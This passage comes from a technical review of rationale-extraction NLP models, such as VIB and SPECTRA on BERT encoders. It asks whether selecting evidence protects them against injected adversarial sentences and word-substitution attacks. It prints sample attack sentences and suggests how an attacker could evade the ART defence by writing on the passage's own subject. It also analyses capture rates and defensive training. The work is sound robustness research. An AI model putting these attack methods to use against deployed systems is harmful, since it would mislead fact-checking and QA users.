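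The other datasets fit the same pattern, though less exactly. MultiRC questions are meant to require several sentences, and the selector may keep only a fifth of the passage, so it can easily miss a sentence it needs. In a beer review, a single phrase about colour or foam is often enough to determine the label, and a selector can find one even if it may keep only 10% of the review.

If the loss in performance comes from poor selection, a better selector should reduce it, and newer work suggests this is possible. Liu and colleagues argue that the usual training, which rewards a selector only for the predictor's success, barely rewards it for finding the rest of the evidence once it has found most of it. Their method, N2R, rewards the selector for choosing text that produces a large vector in the predictor's encoder, on the theory that a network responds strongly to features it has learned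 and weakly to everything else.

With BERT encoders and about 10% of the words, N2R scored 93.5 on beer appearance and 91.0 on aroma, compared with 93.0 and 91.6 for an ordinary BERT classifier. The older RNP method scored 91.5 and 84.0. So on these reviews, N2R matched the ordinary classifier to within the variation between runs.

Liu and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues for the idea that rationales can improve robustness, but didn't test N2R under attack. N2R could be more vulnerable than VIB. A predictor that classifies beer reviews has certainly learned the word "horrible", so an injected "horrible" may produce the strong response that N2R rewards.

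### How often attacks have to occur

When a rationale model is worse on clean text and better on attacked text, the choice depends on how common attacks are. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that contain an attack. Let $c_F$ and $a_F$ be the full-context model's accuracy on clean and attacked text, and $c_R$ and $a_R$ the same for the rationale model. The expected accuracy of the full-context model is $(1-q)\,c_F + q\,a_F$, and that of the rationale model is $(1-q)\,c_R + q\,a_R$. The two are equal when

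$$q^* = \frac{c_F - c_R}{(c_F - c_R) + (a_R - a_F)}$$

On FEVER, VIB scores 2.9 points lower than the full-context model on clean text (87.8 vs. 90.7) and 4.7 points higher under attack (82.6 vs. 77.9). The two models would therefore be equally accurate if 2.9 / (2.9 + 4.7), or 38%, of claims came with an injected sentence. At 10%, the full-context model would be right 89.4% of the time and VIB 87.3%. At 60%, VIB would lead by 84.7% to 83.0%.

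The denominator, 7.6, is also the difference between the two models' drops (12.8 − 5.2). This difference determines how quickly the rationale model catches up as attacks become more common, but it doesn't measure how far behind that model started.

| Dataset | Share of attacked inputs above which VIB is more accurate | The same for SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 38% | Never |
| MultiRC | 90% | 96% |
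| SQuAD | Never | Never |
| Beer | 0% | More accurate even without attacks |
| Hotel | Never | Never |

These figures are rough. If the loss on clean FEVER text were one point smaller and the gain under attack one point larger, the break-even share would be 25%. If the loss were one point larger and the gain one point smaller, it would be 51%. The MultiRC figures depend on gains of 0.6 and 0.3 points, so they are hardly more than a guess.

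The calculation also weights all errors equally. In a fact-checking system, an error caused deliberately may do much more harm than an ordinary one. If an error on attacked text does ten times as much harm, the gain under attack is multiplied by ten, and the break-even share for VIB on FEVER falls to 2.9 / (2.9 + 47), or about 6%. A filter could then be worth having even where attacks are fairly uncommon. Changing the weighting doesn't justify a filter on SQuAD or Hotel, because the full-context model is more accurate there both with and without the attack.

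The attacked scores come from tests whose inserted sentences were not tailored to any model. An attacker who targets VIB's selector could reduce or eliminate its 4.7-point advantage on FEVER. If the advantage disappeared, no attack rate would make up for VIB's lower accuracy on unattacked text.

### Sentence selection for question answering in 2018

Before the five-dataset comparison, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) tested a similar idea on SQuAD in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*. They examined 50 questions and found that 92% of those answerable from the passage needed only one sentence of it. So they built a selector that scores each sentence against the question and passes only the best ones to a question-answering model, or reader.

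Their selector should have two advantages over VIB's. It learns directly from the known position of the answer, so it has much more guidance during training. It also scores each sentence separately, so an injected sentence can rank first but can't change the order of the genuine sentences.

Min and colleagues tested the selector with two readers, DCN+ and the simpler S-Reader, which both predate BERT. In the attack tests, which used Jia and Liang's AddOneSent and AddSent, the reader received only the top-ranked sentence. All scores in the table are F1.

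| Reader and input | Clean text | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCN+, full passage | 83.1 | 63.5 | 52.6 |
| DCN+, top sentence | 79.2 | 67.5 | 59.7 |
| S-Reader, full passage | 79.9 | 66.5 | 57.7 |
| S-Reader, top sentence | 78.7 | 66.5 | 58.5 |

The headline gain of 11.5 points on AddOneSent is over the best previously published system, which used a different reader. Compared with the same reader on the full passage, selection gained 4.0 points for DCN+ and nothing for S-Reader. On AddSent, it gained 7.1 points for DCN+ and 0.8 for S-Reader.

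As in the later study, selection looks better when judged by the drop in score under attack. S-Reader drops about 13 points on AddOneSent with the full passage and about 12 with the top sentence, but both versions score 66.5 under attack. These drops are approximate because the attacked sets cover only some of the clean questions. For DCN+, selection lowers the score by 3.9 points on clean text and raises it by 4.0 on AddOneSent, so the break-even share is about 49%.

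Min and colleagues also gave the readers the sentence that contained the answer, as a perfect selector would. DCN+ scored 84.5 on AddOneSent this way, 17 points higher than with the actual selector. If the reader scores nothing when it gets the wrong sentence, the selector must have chosen correctly about 80% of the time (67.5 / 84.5), and the S-Reader figures give the same estimate. On clean text it chose correctly 91% of the time. By this estimate, the attack roughly doubled the selector's error rate, even though the selector had learned from the answers' positions.

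Selecting sentences also has benefits unrelated to attacks. Both systems answered about five times as fast on SQuAD when they read one sentence instead of a whole passage. On much longer documents from TriviaQA, a quiz-question dataset, the reader model was slightly more accurate with about ten selected sentences than with full paragraphs (60.5 against 59.6). A designer may therefore want a selector for long documents whether or not it adds robustness. The versions of VIB and SPECTRA that Chen and colleagues built don't offer the same time saving, because their selector is a full BERT encoder that has to process the entire input.

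### Other tests of the same claim

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, ran a similar comparison on FEVER and MultiRC at about the same time as Chen and colleagues. They trained only one rationale model without attacked examples, and it learned from gold rationales, so their results can't confirm those for VIB and SPECTRA. Under attack, this model scored higher than the full-context model in two of the four combinations of dataset and encoder and lower in the other two, with differences of no more than 2.7 points.

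In their results, a better encoder also looks like it may be an alternative to adding a selector. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained encoder of the same type, raised the full-context model's score under attack from 78.9 to 83.0 on FEVER and from 62.6 to 76.5 on MultiRC. The gain on FEVER is about the same size as VIB's advantage in the other study, but RoBERTa also improved accuracy on clean text, whereas VIB reduced it. RoBERTa was no less sensitive to the attack on FEVER, where it lost 10.5 points and BERT lost 9.3, but it started from a higher score. Anyone considering a rationale model should therefore compare it with the best full-context model they could run for the same money, which may be much stronger than the one that shares its encoder.

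In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021), a joint model was far harder to fool than plain BERT when an attacker replaced words in film reviews with synonyms. On 100 reviews, one such attack succeeded 97% of the time against BERT and 27% against the joint model. The joint model's classifier reads the whole review, so the improvement can't come from filtering. It probably comes from adversarial training, in which the model learns from deliberately altered examples. An earlier joint model without that training was fooled 96% of the time.

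A limited search for replications from 2025 and 2026 found none. The evidence that a selector trained without gold rationales protects a classifier from injected text therefore rests on the 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, which tested two selection methods with one type of encoder.

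## Finding out why the selector lets injected text through

When a rationale model gives a wrong answer under attack, the selector may have kept the injected text, it may have dropped the genuine evidence, or it may have selected the right text and the predictor made the mistake. Chen and colleagues separate these cases with a four-way split. They applied it on FEVER to VIB and to VIB-sup, a version of VIB whose selector trains on gold rationales as well as task labels. The crafted sentence in this test is always at the start of the passage.

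| Gold rationale | Injected sentence | VIB: share of examples | VIB: accuracy | VIB-sup: share of examples | VIB-sup: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Dropped | 31.8% | 91.1 | 11.3% | 92.4 |
| Kept | Kept | 34.3% | 83.3 | 76.7% | 85.5 |
| Dropped | Dropped | 12.0% | 77.7 | 0.4% | 68.0 |
| Dropped | Kept | 22.0% | 73.6 | 11.5% | 74.1 |

VIB is right 91.1% of the time when it keeps the gold rationale and drops the injected sentence, but only 73.6% of the time when it does the reverse. Weighting each accuracy by its share of the examples gives VIB's overall accuracy under this attack:

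$$0.318\times 91.1 + 0.343\times 83.3 + 0.120\times 77.7 + 0.220\times 73.6 \approx 83.0$$

The table also shows how often each selector keeps the injected sentence (the attack capture rate). VIB keeps it in 34.3% + 22.0% = 56.3% of examples, and VIB-sup in 76.7% + 11.5% = 88.2%. Random selection would keep it about 40% of the time, so both selectors are worse than chance at leaving it out.

VIB makes about 17 errors per 100 examples, and in about a third of them the selector had dropped the injected sentence, so the predictor never received it. If accuracy within each group stayed the same, always dropping the injected sentence while keeping the gold rationale as often as now would raise VIB's overall accuracy from 83.0 to 86.5. Always keeping the gold rationale while capturing the injected sentence as often as now would raise it to 86.7. The two changes would help about equally, but a tester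 who looked only at the capture rate would overlook the second.

These estimates assume that selection causes the differences in accuracy, but the table can't establish this. A confusing passage could lead the selector to choose badly and also be hard for the predictor, whatever sentences it receives. Editing the mask by hand separates the two explanations without retraining. For each wrong answer where the selector kept the injected sentence, the tester sets that sentence's mask entry to zero, leaves the rest unchanged and runs the predictor again. If the answer becomes correct, the injected sentence caused the error. If it doesn't, the tester restores any missing gold sentences and runs the predictor once more. If the answer is still wrong, the error comes from the predictor.

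The experiments point to four reasons the selector keeps injected text, and more than one can apply at once.

### The wording of the injected text

The rationale models did worse than the full-context model on hotel reviews, and Chen and colleagues traced the problem to single words. When the injected sentence called the reviewer's car "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. When it called the car "old" or "new", VIB still selected the adjective 50% of the time, more than three times the 15% expected from random selection. On beer reviews, when the injected sentence called tea "horrible" or "fabulous", a separately trained VIB selected the adjective only 20.5% of the time, about twice the random rate of 10%.

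Comparing the two pairs of hotel adjectives is more informative than comparing the hotel and beer results, because only the adjectives change. The hotel and beer results differ in the model, training data, noun and adjective, so the gap between 98.5% and 20.5% can't be attributed to wording alone.

VIB's attack capture rate on Hotel is 18.4%, about what one would expect if VIB selected the one damaging word in almost every review. Keeping only the adjective from an attack sentence of five or six tokens gives a capture rate of 17% to 20%, so a rate close to the 15% budget doesn't show that the attack is harmless. Gold rationale F1 doesn't reflect the damage either, falling only from 23.5 to 22.6 while accuracy falls by 34.8 points.

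Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they ran the hand-written attack on beer reviews against a SPECTRA model they had trained themselves. Accuracy fell 14 points, from 91.1 to 76.9, although the attack capture rate was only 14.9, which is less than one token of a five-token sentence. Gold rationale F1, by their formula, fell by little more than a point. Chen and colleagues measured an accuracy drop of only 5.7 points for SPECTRA on the same dataset. The two groups trained their models differently and may have used different sentences or positions, so it's hard to say which difference matters. Still, SPECTRA's good result on Beer in 2022 may depend on details of the set-up.

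The selector probably keeps "dirty" and "clean" because keeping them worked well in training. A full-context model labels 99.5% of unattacked hotel reviews correctly, which suggests that a few obvious cues are usually enough to determine the label. As with tea in beer reviews, the selector can do well in training without learning what the adjective describes. One attacked review opens with "My car is very filthy." and later calls the room small but clean, and the model labels it negative. A short rationale may make the model more vulnerable, because it contains less text to offset one strong word than a full review does. That would help explain why the full-context model loses less on Hotel than VIB does, but nobody has tested it.

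To check for this cause, a tester can vary the noun and the adjective independently. For hotel reviews, the tester might add "My car is filthy", "My car is old", "The room is filthy" and "The room is old" separately to the same set of reviews. The room sentences can change a review's correct label, so they should not count towards accuracy. If the selector keeps "filthy" about as often for the car as for the room, it is responding to the word regardless of what it describes. If it keeps "filthy" much less often for the car, it has learned something about the subject of the sentence, and the tester should look for another cause.

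The same check works for tasks with a claim or question, where the injected sentence reuses words from it. The tester can vary how many words the two share and see whether the capture rate rises with the overlap.

### The position of the injected text

VIB's F1 on SQuAD falls from 77.1 to 40.9 when the injected sentence opens the passage, but only to 72.1 when the same sentence comes last. Chen and colleagues suggest that rationale models pick up position biases from their training data, as full-context models do. On FEVER and MultiRC, the attack capture rate falls for all their models as the injected sentence moves from the start of the passage towards the end.

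For SQuAD, they report how the injected sentence's position affects the answer, but not how it affects selection, so there are two possible explanations. The selector may prefer early sentences. Or it may keep the injected sentence wherever it appears, which is quite likely with a budget of 70%, and the predictor may then prefer an answer near the start. A four-way split for each position would tell these apart. If the capture rate is about the same at both ends of the passage, the bias is in the predictor.

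The effect of position on FEVER accuracy is less clear. Chen and colleagues write that an attack at the start does more damage there too, but their tables are hard to reconcile with that. The four-way split gives VIB an accuracy of 83.0 with the attack at the start, while the main results give an average of 82.6 over start and end. If both figures came from the same examples, accuracy with the attack at the end would be 82.2, slightly worse. For VIB-sup, the same calculation gives 84.9 at the start and 77.9 at the end. The split may use the development set and the main results another set, which would make the subtraction invalid. The SQuAD result is much stronger evidence that position affects predictions.

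Two years later, Zhang and colleagues reported the opposite pattern. They used their gradient-based triggers to attack RNP on MultiRC and on Movie, a dataset of film reviews. Triggers near the end of the document had more effect than triggers near the start. They said this was because the evidence in both datasets is usually close to the end.

They also write that their result agrees with the 2022 study, but that study found the start to be the weaker point. The findings differ even on MultiRC, which both studies used. The injected sentence was easier to capture near the start in the 2022 study, while triggers did more damage near the end in theirs. This means the difference can't be explained simply by selectors favouring the place where evidence tends to occur in their training data. That place does vary, since Wikipedia passages often open with the most important facts and film reviewers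 often leave their verdict until last.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The 2022 study measured how often the selector kept a fluent injected sentence, whereas the 2024 triggers are strings of unrelated tokens meant to change which parts of the original text it selects. The selector might be most likely to keep injected text at the start of the input, but change its selection of the original text most when the injection is near the evidence. The models also differ, since the 2022 study did not include RNP.

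Truncation casts further doubt on the explanation about evidence near the end. Zhang and colleagues limit the attacked input to 256 tokens, but their film reviews average 777 tokens and their MultiRC passages 300. The model therefore probably received only about the first third of a typical film review. Truncation would have removed evidence near the end of the full review, so a trigger placed at the end of the shortened text would not have been close to it.

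Neither study supports a general rule about whether injected text is more dangerous at the start or the end of the input. A tester can place the same sentence at every sentence boundary and plot the capture rate and accuracy against position. Repeating the test with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence provides a control. If the selector also keeps that sentence more often at the start, it favours the position regardless of content. If only the crafted sentence is kept more often there, the effect of position depends on the wording. The tester can also plot where the gold rationales fall in the training data after truncation, since a selector that has learned a position bias should favour those positions.

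### Training on gold rationales

In the 2022 experiments, using human-marked evidence made the selector keep more of the attack, even though such evidence seems like a good remedy for a selector that keeps the wrong text. The table gives the task scores before and after the crafted-sentence attack, with the drop in brackets.

| Dataset | VIB | VIB-sup |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 87.8 → 82.6 (5.2) | 90.2 → 81.4 (8.8) |
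| MultiRC | 65.4 → 63.6 (1.8) | 68.7 → 63.7 (5.0) |
| SQuAD | 77.1 → 56.5 (20.6) | 86.5 → 56.5 (30.0) |

Supervision enlarges the drop under attack on all three datasets, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may lead models to overfit to human rationales. But the drop is larger mostly because supervised models score higher without an attack, by 2.4 points on FEVER, 3.3 on MultiRC and 9.4 on SQuAD. Under attack, models with and without supervision score within 1.2 points of each other on FEVER and are practically equal on the other two. So supervision is still worth having if most inputs are clean, but it gives no extra protection against an attack.

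The selector's choices help explain why the gain disappears. On MultiRC, supervision raises gold rationale F1 on unattacked text from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raises the attack capture rate from 35.8 to 58.7. On FEVER, supervision raises the share of attacked examples in which the selector keeps the gold rationale from 66% to 88%, but the capture rate rises from 56% to 88%. The supervised model's predictor is slightly more accurate than VIB's in each of the three groups that contain more than a handful of examples. However, the selector keeps the gold rationale and leaves out the attack text in only 11.3% of the supervised model's examples, compared with 31.8% of VIB's.

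A likely reason is that gold sentences tend to resemble the claim or question. Training on them teaches the selector to look for that resemblance, and the attacker builds the injected sentence out of the same claim or question. The form of the training loss may add to the effect. As Chen and colleagues print it, supervision adds the term

$$\gamma \sum_t -z^*_t \log p_\theta(z_t \mid x)$$

where $z^*_t$ is 1 if annotators marked sentence $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a weight. For an unmarked sentence, the term is zero. It therefore rewards the selector for keeping gold sentences but doesn't directly penalize it for keeping others, unless the code differs from the formula. Nothing in this term would discourage the selector from giving a high score to a sentence that merely looks like evidence.

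Zhang and colleagues also found that supervision did not protect the rationale from their triggers. Supervised selectors kept more triggers and meaningless tokens, and dropped gold tokens that they had previously selected. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supervision gives the attacker more accurate gradients to search with. That may be true of their attack, but it can't explain the 2022 results on FEVER and MultiRC, where the attacker used no gradients. Resemblance to the query is a more plausible explanation for those results.

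These results also make gold rationale F1 a poor guide for choosing a robust model. In Chen and colleagues' results table, the full-context model with rationale supervision has a higher gold rationale F1 than VIB and SPECTRA, both on unattacked FEVER (51.5, against 36.9 and 26.9) and on SQuAD (99.6, against 86.2 and 67.1). It still loses more points under attack than either, which is less surprising given that the evidence it marks doesn't control which text its classifier receives. The paper's text contradicts the table, saying that VIB and SPECTRA have the higher F1 and linking this to their robustness.

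To isolate the effect of supervision, a tester should train the same model with several values of $\gamma$, including zero, and compare the four-way splits. As $\gamma$ increases, gold rationale F1 and the capture rate will probably rise together at first. If the selector picks injected text because it resembles the claim, the capture rate should rise most for injected sentences that share many words with the claim, and hardly at all for random Wikipedia sentences.

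### The selection budget

The last cause is an inference from the published settings, since Chen and colleagues did not vary the budget. Their code, *rationale robustness*, fixes the budget, so even a random selector would keep an injected sentence about 40% of the time on FEVER and 70% on SQuAD. A trained selector that is good at finding evidence can keep it even more often, because a crafted sentence often looks more relevant than anything in the passage except the evidence.

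One of their FEVER examples uses the claim that the Silver Surfer, a comic-book superhero, "appears only in Icelandic comic books". The first of the passage's nine sentences is enough to refute this, because it describes him as a character in American comics. The attack adds "The Carey Hayes appears only in scottish comic books." With a budget of 40%, the selector keeps four of the ten sentences, so even if it ranks the first sentence at the top, it has three more to choose. The other original sentences are mostly about the hero's adventures in space, whereas the injected sentence repeats half the claim. The selector will keep the injected sentence unless at least three of those others rank above it.

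How much spare room the budget leaves depends on how much of the passage is real evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that annotators marked 22.1% of the text as evidence in FEVER and 19.4% in MultiRC. The 40% budget therefore leaves considerable room on FEVER, while the 20% budget leaves almost none on MultiRC. On SQuAD, the evidence is normally just the sentence containing the answer, so the 70% budget leaves room for most of the passage.

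If this explanation is right, the selector should pick the injected sentence along with the evidence when the budget is loose, and in place of the evidence when the budget is tight. Under attack, VIB-sup's gold rationale F1 falls by about 2% of its original value on SQuAD (from 99.5 to 97.8), 12% on FEVER (from 50.6 to 44.3) and 37% on MultiRC (from 36.1 to 22.7). The drop is larger where the budget is tighter, as the explanation predicts, but this is weak evidence because there are only three datasets and they also differ in many other ways.

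If the gold rationale score for SQuAD is the share of questions for which the selector kept the answer sentence, VIB-sup kept it about 98% of the time under attack, yet its F1 fell 30 points to 56.5. Missing evidence can then explain very little of the loss. Most of it probably comes from questions where the predictor received both the answer sentence and the injected one, and answered from the injected one.

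VIB ranks the sentences, so a tester can study the effect of the budget by recording the rank of the injected sentence in each example. The capture rate for any budget is the share of examples in which that rank falls within the cut-off, so one run covers every budget. Accuracy is harder to estimate this way. A predictor trained on 40% of the passage may do badly when it receives 20%, even without an attack, so a fair comparison of accuracy requires a separate model for each budget.

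The rank also indicates whether a smaller budget would help. If the injected sentence usually ranks below the evidence but within the cut-off, a smaller budget will exclude it and lose little evidence. If it often ranks above the evidence, a smaller budget will remove the evidence first. Results on MultiRC suggest that injected sentences do outrank evidence, since the budget there is already close to the share of text that annotators marked, and the supervised selector still captured 58.7% of the injected sentences.

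## Training the selector to leave injected text out

Ordinary training data contains no injected text, so it can't teach a selector to rank crafted sentences below the real evidence. Three published methods therefore alter the training data. Chen and colleagues add random sentences. Zhang and colleagues, in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, add crafted sentences and give the selector their positions during training. Li and colleagues change words instead of adding text.

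| Method | What training adds | What the selector is told | Attack used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented rationale training (ART) | Two random Wikipedia sentences per passage | Don't keep these two sentences | A crafted sentence, which is a kind of text absent from training |
| Attack supervision | One crafted sentence per passage | Keep everything else, or keep only the gold rationale | A crafted sentence from the same procedure, rewritten by people in the SQuAD test |
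| AT-BMC | Changed names, places and numbers, plus small shifts in the word embeddings | Mark the gold rationale | Word replacements found by automatic search |

### Penalising the selection of random sentences

For ART, Chen and colleagues insert two random sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, at random places in the training passage and penalize the selector for choosing either one. They insert only two because the selector's encoder has a maximum input length. ART requires no knowledge of the attack, and plain VIB can use it without gold rationales.

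They describe the penalty as a negative binary cross-entropy but print no formula. A workable version is

$$-\sum_{t\in A}\log\big(1-p_\theta(z_t=1\mid x)\big)$$

where $A$ is the set of inserted sentences. An inserted sentence that the selector would keep with probability 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one that it would keep with probability 0.1 adds only 0.1.

The table gives accuracy before and after the crafted-sentence attack, with the drop in brackets. The last row shows the full-context model with an extra layer that marks evidence.

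| Model | FEVER | FEVER with ART | MultiRC | MultiRC with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | 87.8 → 82.6 (5.2) | 87.6 → 87.0 (0.6) | 65.4 → 63.6 (1.8) | 65.8 → 65.5 (0.3) |
| VIB-sup | 90.2 → 81.4 (8.8) | 90.0 → 86.1 (3.9) | 68.7 → 63.7 (5.0) | 70.3 → 65.7 (4.6) |
| Full-context, marks evidence | 91.9 → 77.1 (14.8) | 91.8 → 78.7 (13.1) | 71.5 → 64.0 (7.5) | 69.3 → 64.8 (4.5) |

The drops here are calculated from the paper's scores because a few of its reported figures contain errors. It lists VIB's drops without ART as 4.2 and 0.7, but the scores give 5.2 and 1.8. Its text also gives ART's reduction in the drop for VIB-sup on FEVER as 5.9 points, but the scores give 4.9.

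On FEVER, ART almost eliminates VIB's drop in accuracy under attack and lowers its accuracy on clean text by only 0.2 points. With ART, VIB becomes more accurate than the plain full-context model once about 25% of inputs are attacked, down from 38% without it. For VIB-sup, this threshold falls from about 13% to 8%. When both are trained with ART, VIB-sup beats VIB by 2.4 points on clean text and trails it by only 0.9 under attack, so it is the better choice for most uses if gold rationales are available.

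The model in the last row of the table is a control. Its classifier reads the whole passage regardless of what the extra layer marks, so ART can help it only through the encoder that the classifier and the extra layer share. It gains 1.6 points under attack on FEVER, while VIB gains 4.4 and VIB-sup gains 4.7, so most of the improvement in the VIB models probably comes from better selection.

The four-way split on FEVER supports this. After ART, VIB has a capture rate of 9.2%, keeping the injected sentence with the gold rationale in 6.0% of examples and without it in 3.2%. VIB-sup has a capture rate of 29.6%, with 25.4% and 4.2% in the same two categories.

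| Share of attacked FEVER examples | VIB | VIB with ART | VIB-sup | VIB-sup with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected sentence kept | 56.3% | 9.2% | 88.2% | 29.6% |
| Gold rationale kept | 66.1% | 71.4% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Gold kept and injected sentence dropped | 31.8% | 65.4% | 11.3% | 63.5% |

After ART, both selectors keep the injected sentence less often than the 40% expected from random selection. If accuracy within each of the four groups had stayed at its level before ART, the change in each group's share of examples alone would have raised VIB's accuracy by 3.7 points and VIB-sup's by a little over 3, which is most of the actual gain in both cases.

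However, ART didn't make VIB better at finding evidence. When VIB drops the injected sentence, it keeps the gold rationale 73% of the time before ART and 72% after. With ART, VIB still drops both the injected sentence and the gold rationale in a quarter of all examples, and a penalty on inserted text can't correct that.

On MultiRC, scores under attack improve less, by 1.9 points for VIB and 2.0 for VIB-sup. Before ART, VIB lost only 1.8 points under attack, so little more improvement was possible. VIB-sup lost 5.0 points before ART and still loses 4.6 with it, partly because ART also raised its score on clean text. Chen and colleagues report the new four-way split only for FEVER, so it isn't clear whether the MultiRC selector still keeps the injected sentence or the predictor fails for some other reason.

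### Why unrelated sentences help against crafted ones

Training on random Wikipedia sentences helps against inserted sentences like "Jason Bourne was unmarried," even though the two look nothing alike. Chen and colleagues note that this is odd but don't explain it.

The selector may be learning to detect sentences that don't fit the surrounding text. A FEVER passage is usually an encyclopedia entry about one subject, so a sentence about Jason Bourne stands out in an entry about Jennifer Lopez. The attacker can't easily avoid this, because changing the name keeps the correct label unchanged. This would also explain the weaker result on MultiRC, where "Jesse and her foe enjoy the moon" fits fairly well into a story about Jenny and her friends on a beach.

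Penalising a selector for keeping irrelevant sentences from the same passage apparently doesn't teach it to reject an attack, whereas penalising it for keeping foreign sentences does, at least on FEVER. Zhang and colleagues trained a selector on gold rationales with a loss that penalises keeping unmarked text, but without any attacked examples. It still kept between 60% and 92% of the attack tokens, compared with 8% to 18% of the other tokens. This counts against the simpler explanation that ART helps only by adding a penalty for keeping unmarked sentences, which VIB-sup's original loss, as printed, lacks. The evidence is only moderate because the two experiments used different selectors.

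If the explanation is right, an attacker can get around ART by writing about the passage's own subject. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, the attacker could add "Jennifer Lopez's manager was unmarried." This doesn't change the correct label, and it fits the passage much better than a sentence about Jason Bourne. Testing such sentences would show whether the capture rate rises back towards 56%. Testing the model on clean documents that change subject partway through would also be useful, because a selector that rejects whatever seems out of place may drop genuine evidence there.

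### Telling the selector which text is the attack

Zhang and colleagues train on crafted sentences directly. They use the AddSent procedure without its human correction step, so some of the sentences are ungrammatical. The claim "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000," for example, becomes "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998." They put the new sentence at a random place in the passage and train on the clean and attacked versions together. The loss has three parts:

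$$\mathrm{CE}(\hat y, y)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat z, z^*)+\lambda_2\lVert \hat z\rVert$$

CE is cross-entropy. The first term compares the predicted label with the correct one, the second compares the selector's mask $\hat z$ with a target mask $z^*$, and the third penalises long selections. They set $\lambda_1$ to 1 and tried values of $\lambda_2$ from 0 to 0.3. The selector chooses individual tokens, with no fixed limit on how many. The predictor always receives the claim or question.

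Researchers have tried two target masks for training the selector to leave out injected text. The first mask has a zero for every attack token and a one for every other token. A selector trained on it keeps 96% to 99.7% of the ordinary text, so it detects injected text, but its mask explains very little about the prediction. The second mask is the gold rationale, which also leaves out the attack.

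The next table shows results for the detector version. All scores were measured under attack, and the last column gives the share of attack tokens that the selector kept. The full-context models in the middle columns were also trained on attacked examples, with one or ten attacked copies of each original, but without labels marking the attack tokens.

| Dataset and encoder | Full-context, clean training | Full-context, one attacked copy | Full-context, ten attacked copies | Rationale model, attack labelled | Attack tokens kept |
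|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC, BERT | 62.6 | 61.6 | 65.9 | 66.2 | 1.4% |
| FEVER, BERT | 78.9 | 84.8 | 84.5 | 87.7 | 0.2% |
| SQuAD, BERT | 62.8 | 80.4 | 78.0 | 83.1 | 27.8% |
| MultiRC, RoBERTa | 76.5 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 85.1 | 6.0% |
| FEVER, RoBERTa | 83.0 | 92.7 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 0.9% |
| SQuAD, RoBERTa | 81.0 | 90.4 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 16.1% |

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the models ignore over 90% of attack tokens. This is true on MultiRC and FEVER, where the same automatic procedure produced the training and test sentences. In the SQuAD test, where people had rewritten the sentences, the BERT model ignores 72% of attack tokens and the RoBERTa model ignores 84%.

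The abstract also claims an improvement of about 10% in robustness, which is the average of six gains ranging from 3.6 to 20.3 points over a full-context model that never trained on an attack. Most of the improvement doesn't require a selector, since training the full-context model on one attacked copy per example already gains 8.0 points on average. The labelled selector adds another 2.4 points, or about 1.6 when compared with the better of the two augmented models in each row.

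The rationale model has the highest score in all six rows, but each score comes from a single training run. Zhang and colleagues ran significance tests on MultiRC and FEVER and found that the rationale model's advantage was not significant with RoBERTa on FEVER. These tests compare two trained models example by example, so they don't measure how much the scores would change if the models were retrained. The rationale model also takes longer to train, needing four hours instead of two and a half with BERT on SQuAD. On clean FEVER text with BERT, it scores 1.4 points below the full-context model trained on one attacked copy.

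A selector trained to match the gold rationale keeps much less of the ordinary text, only 14% to 24%. Accuracy under attack is about the same on FEVER. On MultiRC, it's 3.2 points higher with BERT and 2.6 points lower with RoBERTa, whose selector keeps 32% of the attack tokens.

A short selection can also leave out evidence. In one MultiRC story, all five friends come to Susan's party, and she sends each of them a thank-you card. The question is how many cards she sent, and the attack adds a sentence about Helen sending six. The selector trained on gold rationales drops the attack but also drops the number of friends, so the model rejects the correct answer, five. The detector version gets it right because it keeps almost everything except the attack. On MultiRC with BERT, the detector keeps 98.6% of the human-marked evidence, compared with 57.6% for the selector trained on gold rationales.

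### Robust training without a filter

The classifier in AT-BMC, the joint model from Li and colleagues, reads the whole text, so the model's robustness can't come from leaving text out. AT-BMC stands for adversarial training with a boundary match constraint, an extra loss that helps the model find where each marked passage starts and ends.

Li and colleagues train the model on two kinds of altered example. For the first, they replace names, places and numbers outside the gold rationale, which leaves the evidence and the correct label unchanged. They illustrate the weakness they want to remove with a film review that ends "It is very enjoyable." An ordinary BERT classifier switches from positive to negative after a few edits such as changing "George Sanders" to "Halo Sanders".

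The second kind changes the word embeddings directly. If $x$ now stands for the embeddings and $\delta$ for a small shift, part of the training loss is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The training procedure searches for the shift, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most worsens the classifier's predictions, and then trains the classifier to give the right label despite that shift. Another loss term keeps the predicted probabilities close to those for the unshifted text.

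The drop in attack success from 97% to 27% mentioned earlier was for an attack called PWWS. Li and colleagues ran two other word-replacement attacks on the same 100 film reviews. TextFooler's success rate fell from 99% against plain BERT to 58% against AT-BMC, and TextBugger's fell from 90% to 27%. The replacements in all three attacks differ from those used in training and can fall inside the rationale, so the robustness carries over to some attacks the model hadn't trained on.

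The improvement is probably smaller than the success rates suggest. Under PWWS, AT-BMC classified 38 of the 100 reviews correctly, and the attack's success rate was 27%. If that rate counts only reviews that AT-BMC classified correctly before the attack, there were 52 of them, since 38 is 73% of 52. The TextFooler and TextBugger figures also give 52, but AT-BMC's accuracy on the full test set is 94%. For plain BERT, the same calculation gives 90, which matches its test accuracy. If AT-BMC had started with 94 correct reviews and ended with 38, the success rate would be about 60%. Accuracy under attack is easier to interpret, and it rises from 3% to 38% under PWWS and from 1% to 22% under TextFooler.

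These tests have no attack capture rate because the attacks add no text. Li and colleagues removed parts of the training one at a time, but they measured only clean accuracy and overlap with the gold rationale, so their results don't show which part protects the model against attacks.

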